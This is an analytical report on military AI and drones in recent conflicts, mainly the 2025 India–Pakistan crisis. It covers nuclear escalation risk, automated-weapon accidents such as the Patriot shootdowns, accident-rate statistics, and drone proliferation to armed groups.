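On 9 May, after receiving new intelligence, US Vice President J. D. Vance called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn that the conflict was highly likely to escalate dramatically. The next morning Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, then said that no meeting was planned. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to both governments, and that afternoon Indian and Pakistani officers used their military hotline to agree on a ceasefire. Fewer than 200 people had died, more than 50 of them in firing near the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir.

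### The munition that hit Kirana Hills

Rumours spread in May 2025 that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site near the Sargodha air base that many people associate with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The Indian air force denied it, and Clary found little evidence for it. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, who had led India's armed forces during the crisis, said that an Indian loitering munition had struck the hills by accident. It was searching for radars and ran low on fuel, according to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) reports the statement more cautiously, as something that may have happened.

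If Chauhan is right, a weapon that had failed to find its target hit one of the most dangerous places in Pakistan to strike by mistake. The strike caused no known nuclear response, but Pakistan had no reliable way to tell that it was a mistake. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, told IANS that the weapon hit the hills "very, very accurately". A Pakistani officer could also have judged the strike accurate and concluded that India was practising for an attack on Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

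Katoch also thinks this incident made the United States take the crisis seriously. That can't be right if the munition fell during the strikes on Sargodha on 10 May, because Vance had already called Modi.

The accident is relevant to autonomous weapons because the Harop is partly autonomous. Quwa, a Pakistani defence publication, describes it as able to identify and attack targets by itself, while The New Arab describes an operator ordering it to dive. Nobody has said publicly how much control an operator had in this case. In either mode, someone has to decide beforehand what the weapon should do when its fuel runs out and where it must never come down. Business Today's *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'* (2026) reports that V. P. Malik, a former Indian army chief, warned after Chauhan's statement that escalation could become harder to control in future.

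### How much AI did India use?

Indian officers say they used AI extensively during Operation Sindoor. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems at the time, said software trained on 26 years of data could identify where "a gun or missile unit" would be on the border, according to The Defense Post's *AI Gives India 94% Precision Edge in Operation Sindoor*. The software combined feeds from drones, radars and satellites on one screen. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports his claim that it achieved 94 per cent accuracy, with people still involved in decisions. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) adds that another program tracked signals from Pakistani sensors and a third forecast the weather for the artillery.

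These claims come from the officer responsible for the software, and the 94 per cent is hard to interpret. If a program identifies 100 gun positions and 94 are correct, it could be called 94 per cent accurate even if it missed another 400 guns.

Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026) are more critical in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, reporting that Indian networks did not connect well, that staff combined data slowly by hand, and that India failed to track Pakistan's air force continuously. Both accounts could be true, since software can predict the position of artillery that rarely moves and still lose track of aircraft. But the public evidence shows only that India had such software, not that it changed the outcome. The best-documented automation in the crisis was the radar seeker in the Harpy and Harop, a much older technology than machine learning.

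### A limited option or a way in?

One interpretation of the crisis is that drones gave leaders a less dangerous option than sending crewed aircraft. After India lost jets on 7 May, it turned to Harops to avoid losing more aircraft and pilots, according to an analyst quoted by The New Arab. Clary found no evidence that either side's crewed aircraft entered the other's airspace at any point. The drone exchanges of 8 and 9 May also seem to have killed few people. Raashed's *Future Of Drone Warfare In South Asia* says that both countries used small tactical drones and held back their larger ones, but it also mentions reports that Pakistan used the TB2, one of the larger kind.

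Drones may instead have opened the way to deeper attacks. India's drones targeted radars, and each successful strike left Pakistan less able to stop the missiles that followed. A Pakistani military source quoted by Quwa claimed that some Harop drones carried equipment to record radar signals to prepare for a much larger attack, and that Pakistan spoiled the plan by switching its radars off. India says that the Harops hit their targets. According to The Diplomat (2025), India launched drones and missiles together at three air bases on 10 May. India cited Pakistan's drones as its reason for that night's strikes.

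The order of events counts against the strongest version of each interpretation. India began with missile strikes deep inside Punjab, before any exchange of drones, so it did not need drones to reach that far. Drones also did not keep the fighting limited for long, and they seem to have prolonged it. Clary thinks the crisis could have ended on 7 May, after India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down jets. Drones let both sides continue for two more days at little cost, while Pakistan's denials made it impossible to agree on whose turn it was to retaliate.

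Whether drones helped or did harm depends on what Pakistan would have done without them. If it would have fired ballistic missiles on 7 May, drones delayed the worst of the fighting and gave diplomats two days. But if it would have stopped, they prolonged a crisis that was nearly over. Nobody outside Pakistan's leadership knows what it would have done, and its leaders may not know either.

### What one crisis cannot show

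Drones, nuclear weapons, lost jets and American pressure all affected the same four days of fighting, so no one can separate their effects. It is also risky to treat the outcome as proof that such fighting is safe. If one in ten such crises led to nuclear war, 90% would still end without it, and if one in a hundred did, 99% would. A single crisis that ended without nuclear war is barely any help in distinguishing between these two levels of risk.

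Many people in both countries have nevertheless become confident that the two can fight without using nuclear weapons. Lalwani and colleagues report that India now believes it can fight a conventional war without provoking nuclear use, and that its officers favour "non-contact warfare", or missile and drone strikes without a ground invasion. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says air power, once thought escalatory, "has been normalized". Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) says both sides see room for conventional escalation below the nuclear threshold. If each government relies on the other's restraint, both may go further in the next crisis.

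In November 2025, a car bomb killed more than a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort. India treated the bombing as terrorism but did not strike Pakistan, which is limited evidence that having drones does not make a strike automatic.

Both states have kept buying military equipment. *Beyond Conventional War*, an opinion article by the retired Indian general Hasnain, reports that a Turkish company agreed in September 2026 to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones over three years, partly through local assembly. India has accelerated a $3.2 billion programme for 52 military satellites and plans a national air-defence network by 2035. In November 2026 its defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told air force commanders to be fully prepared for one-way attack drones and for defence against them, according to the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026). Raashed expects India's shortage of fighter squadrons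 to push it towards larger drones, and expects Pakistan to follow.

### How to destroy a mobile missile launcher

The drones of May 2025 carried conventional explosives, and so will most military AI. It can still affect nuclear risk if it helps one state to threaten the other's nuclear forces. Pakistan keeps many of its nuclear missiles on lorries that can move and hide, and an attacker would have to complete several steps to destroy one:

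1. Find something that might be a launcher, using satellites, drones or intercepted signals.
2. Identify it as a real launcher and not a decoy or a fuel lorry.
3. Follow it until a weapon arrives.
4. Hit it and destroy it.

The attacker has to do this for every launcher at nearly the same time, because any that survive can fire back. AI helps most with searching images and telling launchers from lorries. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker succeeds at the four steps 90, 90, 80 and 80 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives a 52 per cent chance of destroying any one launcher. If AI and better sensors raise the figures to 98, 98, 95 and 90 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

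| Launchers | Average number that survive at 52% | Chance that none survives | Average number that survive at 82% | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 4% | 0.9 | 37% |
| 20 | 9.6 | Almost zero | 3.6 | 2% |
| 100 | 48 | Almost zero | 18 | Almost zero |

A state with 100 launchers can lose most of them and still retaliate, but for a state with five, the chance of being able to retaliate falls from near certainty to not much better than even. The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a hacked command network revealed the location of every launcher at once, the state could lose even a larger force, while one good type of decoy might save all of its launchers.

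An attacker would still be reckless to try this against 20 launchers, because on average three or four would survive. But a country may fear such an attack even if its rival never intends one. Pakistan can't inspect India's software, so when an Indian general says that it locates missile units with 94 per cent accuracy, Pakistani planners can't tell whether that includes nuclear launchers or is a boast. It is safer for them to assume the worst. They could respond by moving launchers out of their bases early in a crisis, or by letting officers in the field fire without further orders. Both would look to India like preparations for a nuclear attack.

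Pakistan has about 170 nuclear warheads, so it is less vulnerable than the state with five launchers. But some of its weapons are bombs carried by aircraft, and India showed in 2025 that it could hit Pakistani air bases.

### SIPRI on conventional AI and nuclear war

In June 2025 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published an analysis by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of how AI used outside nuclear forces could lead to nuclear escalation. They argue that conventional and nuclear forces often share missiles, command posts or satellites, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Russia's Iskander missile, for example, can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A cyberattack meant to disrupt conventional forces could hit a satellite that nuclear forces also use, and the victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

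AI advice could mislead the leaders of nuclear-armed rivals about each other's intentions. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it is much less reliable at working out what a government intends. A leader who sees a confident prediction of a rival's intentions may not realize that it is unreliable.

Their third concern, shown in the table, is that autonomous weapons and better surveillance could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. They expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, but name India, Pakistan and North Korea among the states whose smaller forces may become more vulnerable. The danger depends on how a state keeps its weapons. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and normally stores warheads apart from launchers, so a mistaken launch would take longer. The short distance to Pakistan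 increases the danger because missiles would arrive within minutes.

Forces that are only close together can cause similar confusion, as India's strike on the Nur Khan base shows. The offices that plan Pakistan's nuclear operations are in the same military district as the base, a little over a kilometre away. Clary thinks that India meant to send a political message and was still well short of attacking nuclear forces, but also cites Indian media reports of intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared strikes on its command system next. Ordinary missiles could cause that fear without AI, so AI would add to an existing danger.

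The SIPRI analysis explains how escalation could happen but does not estimate how likely it is. The closest real test is Ukraine, whose drones have hit Russian nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar. Russia added uncrewed aircraft to the attacks that might justify nuclear use under its doctrine, but it did not use nuclear weapons. That is reassuring about Russia, but a state with a small arsenal would have more reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

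### Why tracking may not be enough

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz doubts that AI will make it practical to destroy a nuclear force. An attacker who locates a launcher still has to pass its position to a weapon, and the launcher will have moved by the time the weapon arrives.

Suppose people take 15 minutes to analyse an image, a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, and a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour. After 25 minutes, the launcher could be almost 17 kilometres away in any direction, within an area of about 870 square kilometres. If software cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks by about four-fifths, to 170 square kilometres, which is still far too large for one missile. AI cannot speed up the missile, so the attacker would need to keep watching the launcher and correct the missile's course in flight.

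Loitering munitions weaken this argument, because a weapon already circling overhead needs only seconds to dive. But it would have to survive over enemy territory, and India would need many of them over Pakistan before the attack began, which Pakistan would almost certainly notice. The 2026 campaign in which machine vision helped to find Iranian launchers shows that the method can work when the attacker controls the air, but India did not control the air over Pakistan in 2025.

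Horowitz considers submarines even harder to track. Small underwater drones have little battery power, and water blocks most radio signals, so the drones would struggle to follow a submarine and report its position. Seabed sensors could watch narrow passages, but tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would require a very large number of sensors. The difficulty of tracking submarines protects India more than Pakistan, whose nuclear forces are mainly on land.

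These arguments assume today's technology, and Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expected. They also concern what an attacker could actually do. A technical argument that convinces Indian engineers may not reassure Pakistani generals, who have to consider the possibility that the engineers are wrong.

### The Korean peninsula

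North Korea is more exposed than Pakistan. It has about 50 warheads, a small territory and an enemy whose ally has the world's best surveillance. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it openly plans to find and destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack seems imminent. Under a 2022 North Korean law, the country's nuclear forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers their command. SIPRI fears this combination of a small arsenal and opposing conventional forces that are getting better at finding it. However, both the plan and the law also serve as threats and may exaggerate what either side would do.

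Drones have also caused crises on the Korean peninsula. In October 2024, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang. South Korean prosecutors later charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, with ordering the flights to provoke the North and create an excuse for martial law. If the charge is true, Yoon used drones because they might start a clash. Theories that states show restraint after losing a drone don't account for leaders who want to provoke a clash.

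### Would AI weapons replace the bomb?

A state that can defend itself with conventional weapons has less need for nuclear ones, so selling it advanced arms might keep it from building a bomb. The United States supplied Pakistan with F-16 fighters in the 1980s partly for this reason, but Pakistan continued its nuclear programme. Forty fighters did not make Pakistan India's equal, so the case shows only that limited help failed. South Korea is a stronger example because it has excellent conventional forces and American protection, yet polls still find that over 70 per cent of its people want the country to have its own nuclear weapons, although the government has not tried to build any.

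Military AI may instead give the buyer's rival a reason to seek or expand nuclear forces. SIPRI thinks that concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. A middle power without nuclear weapons could reason the same way if its neighbour gained a large lead in military AI. Iran's drones and missiles did not protect it from attack in 2025 or 2026, which may persuade other governments that only a nuclear weapon would have done so.

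AI could also make a secret nuclear programme easier or harder to detect. It can search satellite images and trade records for signs of one, but it can also help engineers solve technical problems faster and disguise purchases. David Allison and Stephen Herzog modelled both effects in 2025. In their simulations, AI rapidly improves the technologies that help states build nuclear weapons, while detection improves only in occasional steps. Between those steps, inspectors become less certain of what they would notice. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection may not be enough unless governments also control those technologies. Their result depends on the growth rates they chose, which nobody has measured.

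Speed matters because a faster programme gives other states less time to discover it. For example, if they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a programme each year, one that takes ten years has an 11 per cent chance of staying hidden. If AI cuts the time to five years, that chance rises to 33 per cent. The yearly chance of discovery would then have to rise to 35 per cent to bring the chance of staying hidden back down to about 12 per cent.

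AI is unlikely to halve the time in practice, because much of the work is physical. A state still has to obtain uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce bomb material are hard to hide. A government that discovers a rival's programme may also decide to bomb it, as Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

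## Do newer operators have more accidents?

The Harop that reportedly hit Kirana Hills belonged to armed forces that had owned such munitions for about a decade. Horowitz's argument about trust implies that beginners should have more accidents than experienced users. Whether beginners are more dangerous depends partly on whether accidents are caused by the machine, its operators or its designers.

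### Why complex systems fail

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, meaning their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. The two features call for opposite remedies, because fast-spreading failures need firm central control, while unforeseen ones need people on the spot who are free to improvise.

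In the late 1980s, researchers at Berkeley objected that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. On aircraft carriers and in air traffic control, they found that people deferred to whoever knew most, whatever their rank, and took small failures seriously. Authority moved between headquarters and the front line as the situation required. Sagan, whose reply to Waltz is based on the same debate, sided mostly with Perrow.

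Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks both camps focus too late in the process, on what happens after an army receives a system. By then the developers have made most of the decisions that matter for safety. American contractors have usually written military software in a fixed order, from requirements to design to code to testing. Soldiers first try it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive.

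Perrow's theory implies that new and experienced operators of the same system should have similar accident rates. According to the Berkeley researchers, beginners should have more accidents until they build up good habits. On Ding's account, buyers inherit the designers' mistakes, so their accident rates depend heavily on which system they buy.

### What AI changes

AI makes military systems more complex in Perrow's sense. Recognition software may mislabel a lorry with high confidence on terrain missing from its training data, and nothing on the screen warns the crew. A software update can fix that error and introduce another elsewhere. Military systems, unlike most power stations, also face an enemy looking for combinations of inputs that nobody tested.

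Mixing suppliers adds further interactions between systems. A state might connect an American radar, a European fighter and a Turkish drone. Each manufacturer has tested its own product, but nobody, except perhaps the buyer, has tested the three together.

The Berkeley remedy is also harder to apply, because it relies on deferring to the person who knows most, and the expert on an imported model may be an engineer in another country. Ding adds that much of the research on reliable organisations covered operations outside combat, where operators did not have to weigh safety against winning.

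But only some military AI is tightly coupled. If a surveillance drone crashes, the drone beside it keeps flying. Targeting software that an analyst checks over several hours may be complex, but the analyst has time to catch a mistake. An air-defence battery that has a minute to fire has both of Perrow's features, complexity and tight coupling.

### What happens when more states have the weapon

Even if newer operators are as safe as experienced ones, more operators should mean more accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each operator of an autonomous weapon has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in any year. With three operators, the chance that none has an accident is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one accident is 5.9 per cent. With twenty operators, it is 33.2 per cent.

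This calculation assumes that accidents are independent, that every state uses the weapon equally and that skill never changes. The other rows of the table relax these assumptions.

| Assumption | At least one accident a year with three operators | With twenty operators |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator has a separate 2% risk | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Half of that risk comes from a fault that all of them share | 3.9% | 19.0% |
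| The first three use the weapon ten times as much, the other 17 a tenth as much | 45.5% | 47.3% |
| The first three have a 1% risk, the 17 beginners 5% | 3.0% | 59.4% |
| The beginners have learned, and everyone has a 1% risk | 3.0% | 18.2% |

If operators share a fault, such as a bad software update, an accident in any given year is less likely, but twenty could happen at once. If risk rises with use, adding 17 states that seldom use the weapon hardly changes the danger. The beginners' skill makes the biggest difference. The chance of an accident in a given year is more than half while they are learning and falls below a fifth once they have learned. The number of countries with a weapon is therefore a poor guide to danger unless one also knows how much they use it and how fast they improve.

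### The Patriot in 2003

The best-documented accidents with automated weapons involve the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its computer works out what the object is and how to hit it. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The software follows rules written by engineers and does not use machine learning, so these accidents are evidence about how people work with automation, but not about the errors that trained models make.

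On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of failures. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, backup signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider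 air picture. The army had also trained the battery's crew to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Perrow's theory fits the way these failures coincided, and the Berkeley theory fits the training. But Ding points out that the Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in exercises. In 2005, a Pentagon advisory board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem.

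After the Tornado accident, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), this precaution contributed to the next accident. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, shooting down an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green say that people made the final decision to fire in both accidents, but in Hawley's account nobody knowingly decided to fire in the second.

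The US Army already had experience with the Patriot, which it had fielded in 1984. Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, thinks this experience made things worse. The original guidance was not to use automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The army was so pleased with the results that it relied on the mode too much. Hawley warned against this in 1992, without success.

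Even in an army with 19 years of experience, the individual crews may still have been inexperienced. FlightGlobal, drawing on an American report, describes the operators who shot down the Tornado as newly trained and watching up to 50 radar tracks. The British summary describes them as fully trained. These descriptions can both be true if the operators had only recently finished their training.

Neither accident led to a wider conflict because the victims were allies. British and American investigators shared witness statements and other evidence.

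### Two airliners

An Iranian air-defence unit shot down Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner, near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence crews were expecting American retaliation.

The unit was using a Russian-made Tor system, which tracks aircraft automatically but leaves the decision to fire to its operator. According to Iran's official investigation, the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees, and a plane climbing away from the airport seemed to be flying towards Tehran. The operator could not reach headquarters and fired without permission. Canadian investigators found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but criticised the country for leaving its airspace open and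 for explaining too little. Nothing in the public record suggests that AI was involved.

Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. The accident did not restart the fighting, mainly because the missile had not hit an American target and both governments were already backing away from war. Most of the dead were Iranians or people of Iranian origin, and the public directed its anger largely at Iran's own leaders.

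The United States had made a similar mistake in 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the plane as it climbed, but the crew reported that it was descending. Their screens gave its altitude without showing whether it was rising or falling, so they had to compare readings in their heads. Ding reports that an engineer who had served on ships in the Vietnam War argued for adding an indicator of altitude change while the system was in development, but lost the argument. Iran did not openly retaliate, and two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its long war with Iraq.

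### The missile that flew into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead, and nobody died.

India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An air force inquiry later found that officers had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. The air force told a court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached. There is no evidence that AI played any part. The missile steered itself in flight, as cruise missiles have done for decades, but the failure happened on the ground.

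Pakistan tracked the missile and did not fire back. India said nothing for two days, although the two armies have a hotline. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one. The accident was relatively easy to tolerate because it involved one unarmed missile at a quiet time. If the same launch had happened in May 2025, when the two countries were exchanging missiles, Pakistan would have had little reason to believe it was a mistake.

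### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes people familiar with the incident who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet. It isn't clear whether the American aircraft were transmitting codes identifying them as friendly.

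Iranian pilots have since said that their low-level raid on an American base in Kuwait caused the confusion (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). Binnie notes that nobody has corroborated the story that a single Kuwaiti jet shot down all three aircraft.

Within days of the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) presented it as a warning about AI, but identified no AI system that had failed. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, the immediate mistake was probably human. Kuwait has also flown F/A-18s since the early 1990s, so it was not a new operator of the aircraft.

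A week later, an explosion over a neighbourhood in Bahrain injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. The American command blamed an Iranian drone. Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, traced the path of a Patriot interceptor from videos and satellite images and concluded that it had probably misfired and exploded above the houses. The interceptor came from a site where a battery had stood since at least 2009. Lewis and colleagues think Americans were operating it, not Bahrain's forces, which were new to the system and had received their own Patriots only in 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), Bahrain later admitted that a Patriot was involved but said that it had hit a drone.

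On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The pilot survived. In December 2024, an American cruiser shot down an American jet over the Red Sea. The reports give no evidence that AI was at fault in either case.

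### No data on accident rates

Few of these accidents involved a country that was new to the weapon.

| Accident | Operator and system | Approximate years in service |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | United States, Aegis | 5 |
| Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | United States, Patriot | 19 |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Iran, Tor | 13 |
| Missile launch, 2022 | India, BrahMos | 17 |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Kuwait, F/A-18 (suspected) | Over 30 |

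Experience may still help prevent accidents. Experienced armed forces fight more, so they have more chances to make mistakes. The United States also publishes more about its mistakes than most countries do. A new operator's drone crash in a remote part of its own country may never appear in any record.

There is no adequate data on accident rates, either for military AI or for comparing new and experienced operators of similar weapons. In a Brookings Institution exchange on military AI, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao says there is too little information on real failures to calculate probabilities.

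An accident rate also depends heavily on its denominator. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 Patriot engagements in 2003, including one in which an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Hawley counts two among 11. The Patriot looks alarmingly unreliable by either count, but much safer when incidents are compared with the number of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The Pentagon's advisory board noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, giving Patriot units millions of such chances.

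Loss counts from the 2026 war have the same problem. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by early October, three of them to friendly fire. It does not record how often aircraft came within range of friendly weapons, so nobody can use it to compare the friendly-fire rates of Kuwaiti and American crews.

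The most useful figures cover one operator over time. The *Washington Post* reported in 2014 that the US Air Force's Predator drones had about 14 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours in their first dozen years, and fewer than five after 2009. This drop is consistent with operators learning from experience, but the aircraft also improved, and a new buyer would get the improved version.

Even with good records, it would take years to settle the question. Suppose 20 new operators each have a 4 per cent chance of an accident each year, and 20 experienced operators each have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the new operators would have had about four accidents and the experienced ones about two. But if the two groups were equally safe, the new operators would still have at least four of the six accidents about a third of the time, by chance.

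### Testing a system someone else built

A state can reduce the risk of accidents by testing a weapon before relying on it. Experienced operators should have a clear advantage here because they have firing ranges, specialist engineers, recordings of earlier operations and enough equipment to use some up in tests.

An army needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 100 uses. If it can afford only 20 trials and all succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. Bahrain bought two Patriot batteries with nine launchers between them, and can hardly spare one for months of trials. Simulations are cheaper, but a buyer may have to trust the supplier's assumptions about how the weapon and its targets behave.

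Large testing programmes also have weaknesses. Before the *Vincennes* accident, American auditors found that Aegis crews could predict the direction, timing and type of a practice attack. An army can also discover a fault and not fix it, as happened with the Patriot's identification problems. Pressure to keep up with rivals makes this more likely, as *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns.

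Importing a system gives a newer operator some protection against accidents. A retired American serviceman told New Lines Magazine that exported Patriots come with American staff who oversee training, maintenance and operations. A later buyer also benefits from fixes the first user made after its own accidents.

A country that buys a military AI system also inherits any flaws in its design. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that unreliable behaviour in unusual situations and opaque decisions are design problems, and that the conditions for meaningful human oversight are "largely fixed" once a system enters service. Better-trained crews can work around some faults but can't redesign the software.

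A design may also suit its original purpose better than the buyer's. The Patriot's automatic mode used logic from Safeguard, an American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. According to Hawley, that logic made sense in a nuclear war, where almost anything approaching was hostile, but not in lower airspace full of friendly aircraft. The US Army had this problem with software from its own earlier system, and a foreign buyer with different terrain, neighbours and air traffic could easily have it too.

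New operators sometimes find faults that experienced ones miss. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could store only approximately, so its clock drifted the longer it ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

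Israel had only just received its first Patriots, but it noticed the drift and told the Americans two weeks before the attack. The specialists wrote a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The correction reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Israel had excellent engineers and a supplier that would listen to it, though not act quickly enough. A new buyer with neither would probably not have noticed the drift.

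### How a malfunction becomes a crisis

Most accidents do not lead to crises. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes how one could lead to a crisis between the United States and China, and the same steps apply equally well to smaller states.

The sequence begins when something goes wrong inside a system or a government uses the system dangerously. The technical causes include errors that engineers can identify, errors inside a model that they can't explain, and signals distorted by natural causes, such as activity in space. The system then acts, for instance by firing or crossing a border, and this has an effect, such as deaths or a destroyed radar. Finally, the harmed state responds by limiting the damage, fighting the forces it holds responsible or retaliating more widely. If it uses AI in its response, that system can also fail and start the sequence again.

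The harmed state sees the action and its effect, but not the cause. Pakistan could track the BrahMos from the moment it turned towards the border, but it could not see the connectors on the Indian launcher. AI could make the cause harder to find, because the state that owns a faulty system may not know it either. In Bahrain, the American command blamed an enemy drone on the day of the explosion. If it was mistaken and the two sides had been at peace, the accusation could have started a conflict over an accident in which the enemy played no part.

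Sisson offers the model as a way to organise discussion, not as a forecast, and says there is no accepted way to estimate how likely such a crisis is. The result depends heavily on how often accidents harm a rival state and how often that harm leads to retaliation. Twenty operators, each with a 2 per cent annual risk, would average 0.4 accidents a year. If one accident in ten harmed a rival and one in ten of those led to retaliation, there would be one retaliation every 250 years on average. If both shares were one in three, there would be one every 22 or 23 years.

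Both shares probably rise during a crisis, when forces are close together and each government expects an attack. They also depend on the operator's neighbours. An Australian drone that strays will most likely fall into the sea, while an Indian or Pakistani one may come down near an air base.

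## Do the weapons spread further and draw in the great powers?

A country that recovers a rival's drone can take it apart and copy it. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later built aircraft modelled on it. Israel said the Iranian drone it shot down in February 2018 was one of these copies. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that the United States has copied a captured Iranian attack drone, the Shahed.

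Governments also sell weapons or give them away, smugglers carry parts across borders, and trained people take their skills with them. If military AI spreads by the same routes, supplying one middle power may mean supplying some of its clients and enemies as well. Great powers could then be on opposite sides of more wars.

### What passes easily and what doesn't

Small drones are easy to get. Experts quoted in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) say insurgents in Mali fly commercial models that cost a few hundred dollars, which smugglers bring into the desert and fighters refit for war.

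Learning to use these weapons well takes longer. A spokesman for Mali's separatists, now called the Azawad Liberation Front, said that Ukrainians trained the group in a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. The group first sent attack drones against Malian troops and their Russian allies about ten months later. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a September 2026 CNN report that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists were training the group's fighters and helping to run its operations. The group denies that Ukrainians take part directly in its operations, and Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups.

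JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate that fights alongside the separatists, may have taught itself to use armed drones. Reuters could not establish whether the group had benefited from its ally's training. In September 2023, JNIM dropped two bombs from a quadcopter, and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, the conflict monitor ACLED had recorded 187 JNIM drone attacks.

War zones are a good place for armed groups to learn to use drones, but they can also learn elsewhere. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, well before reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. In Myanmar, an engineer working in a cave builds drones for rebels with a 3-D printer, parts from Chinese commercial models and advice from online chat rooms, according to Schwartz and colleagues.

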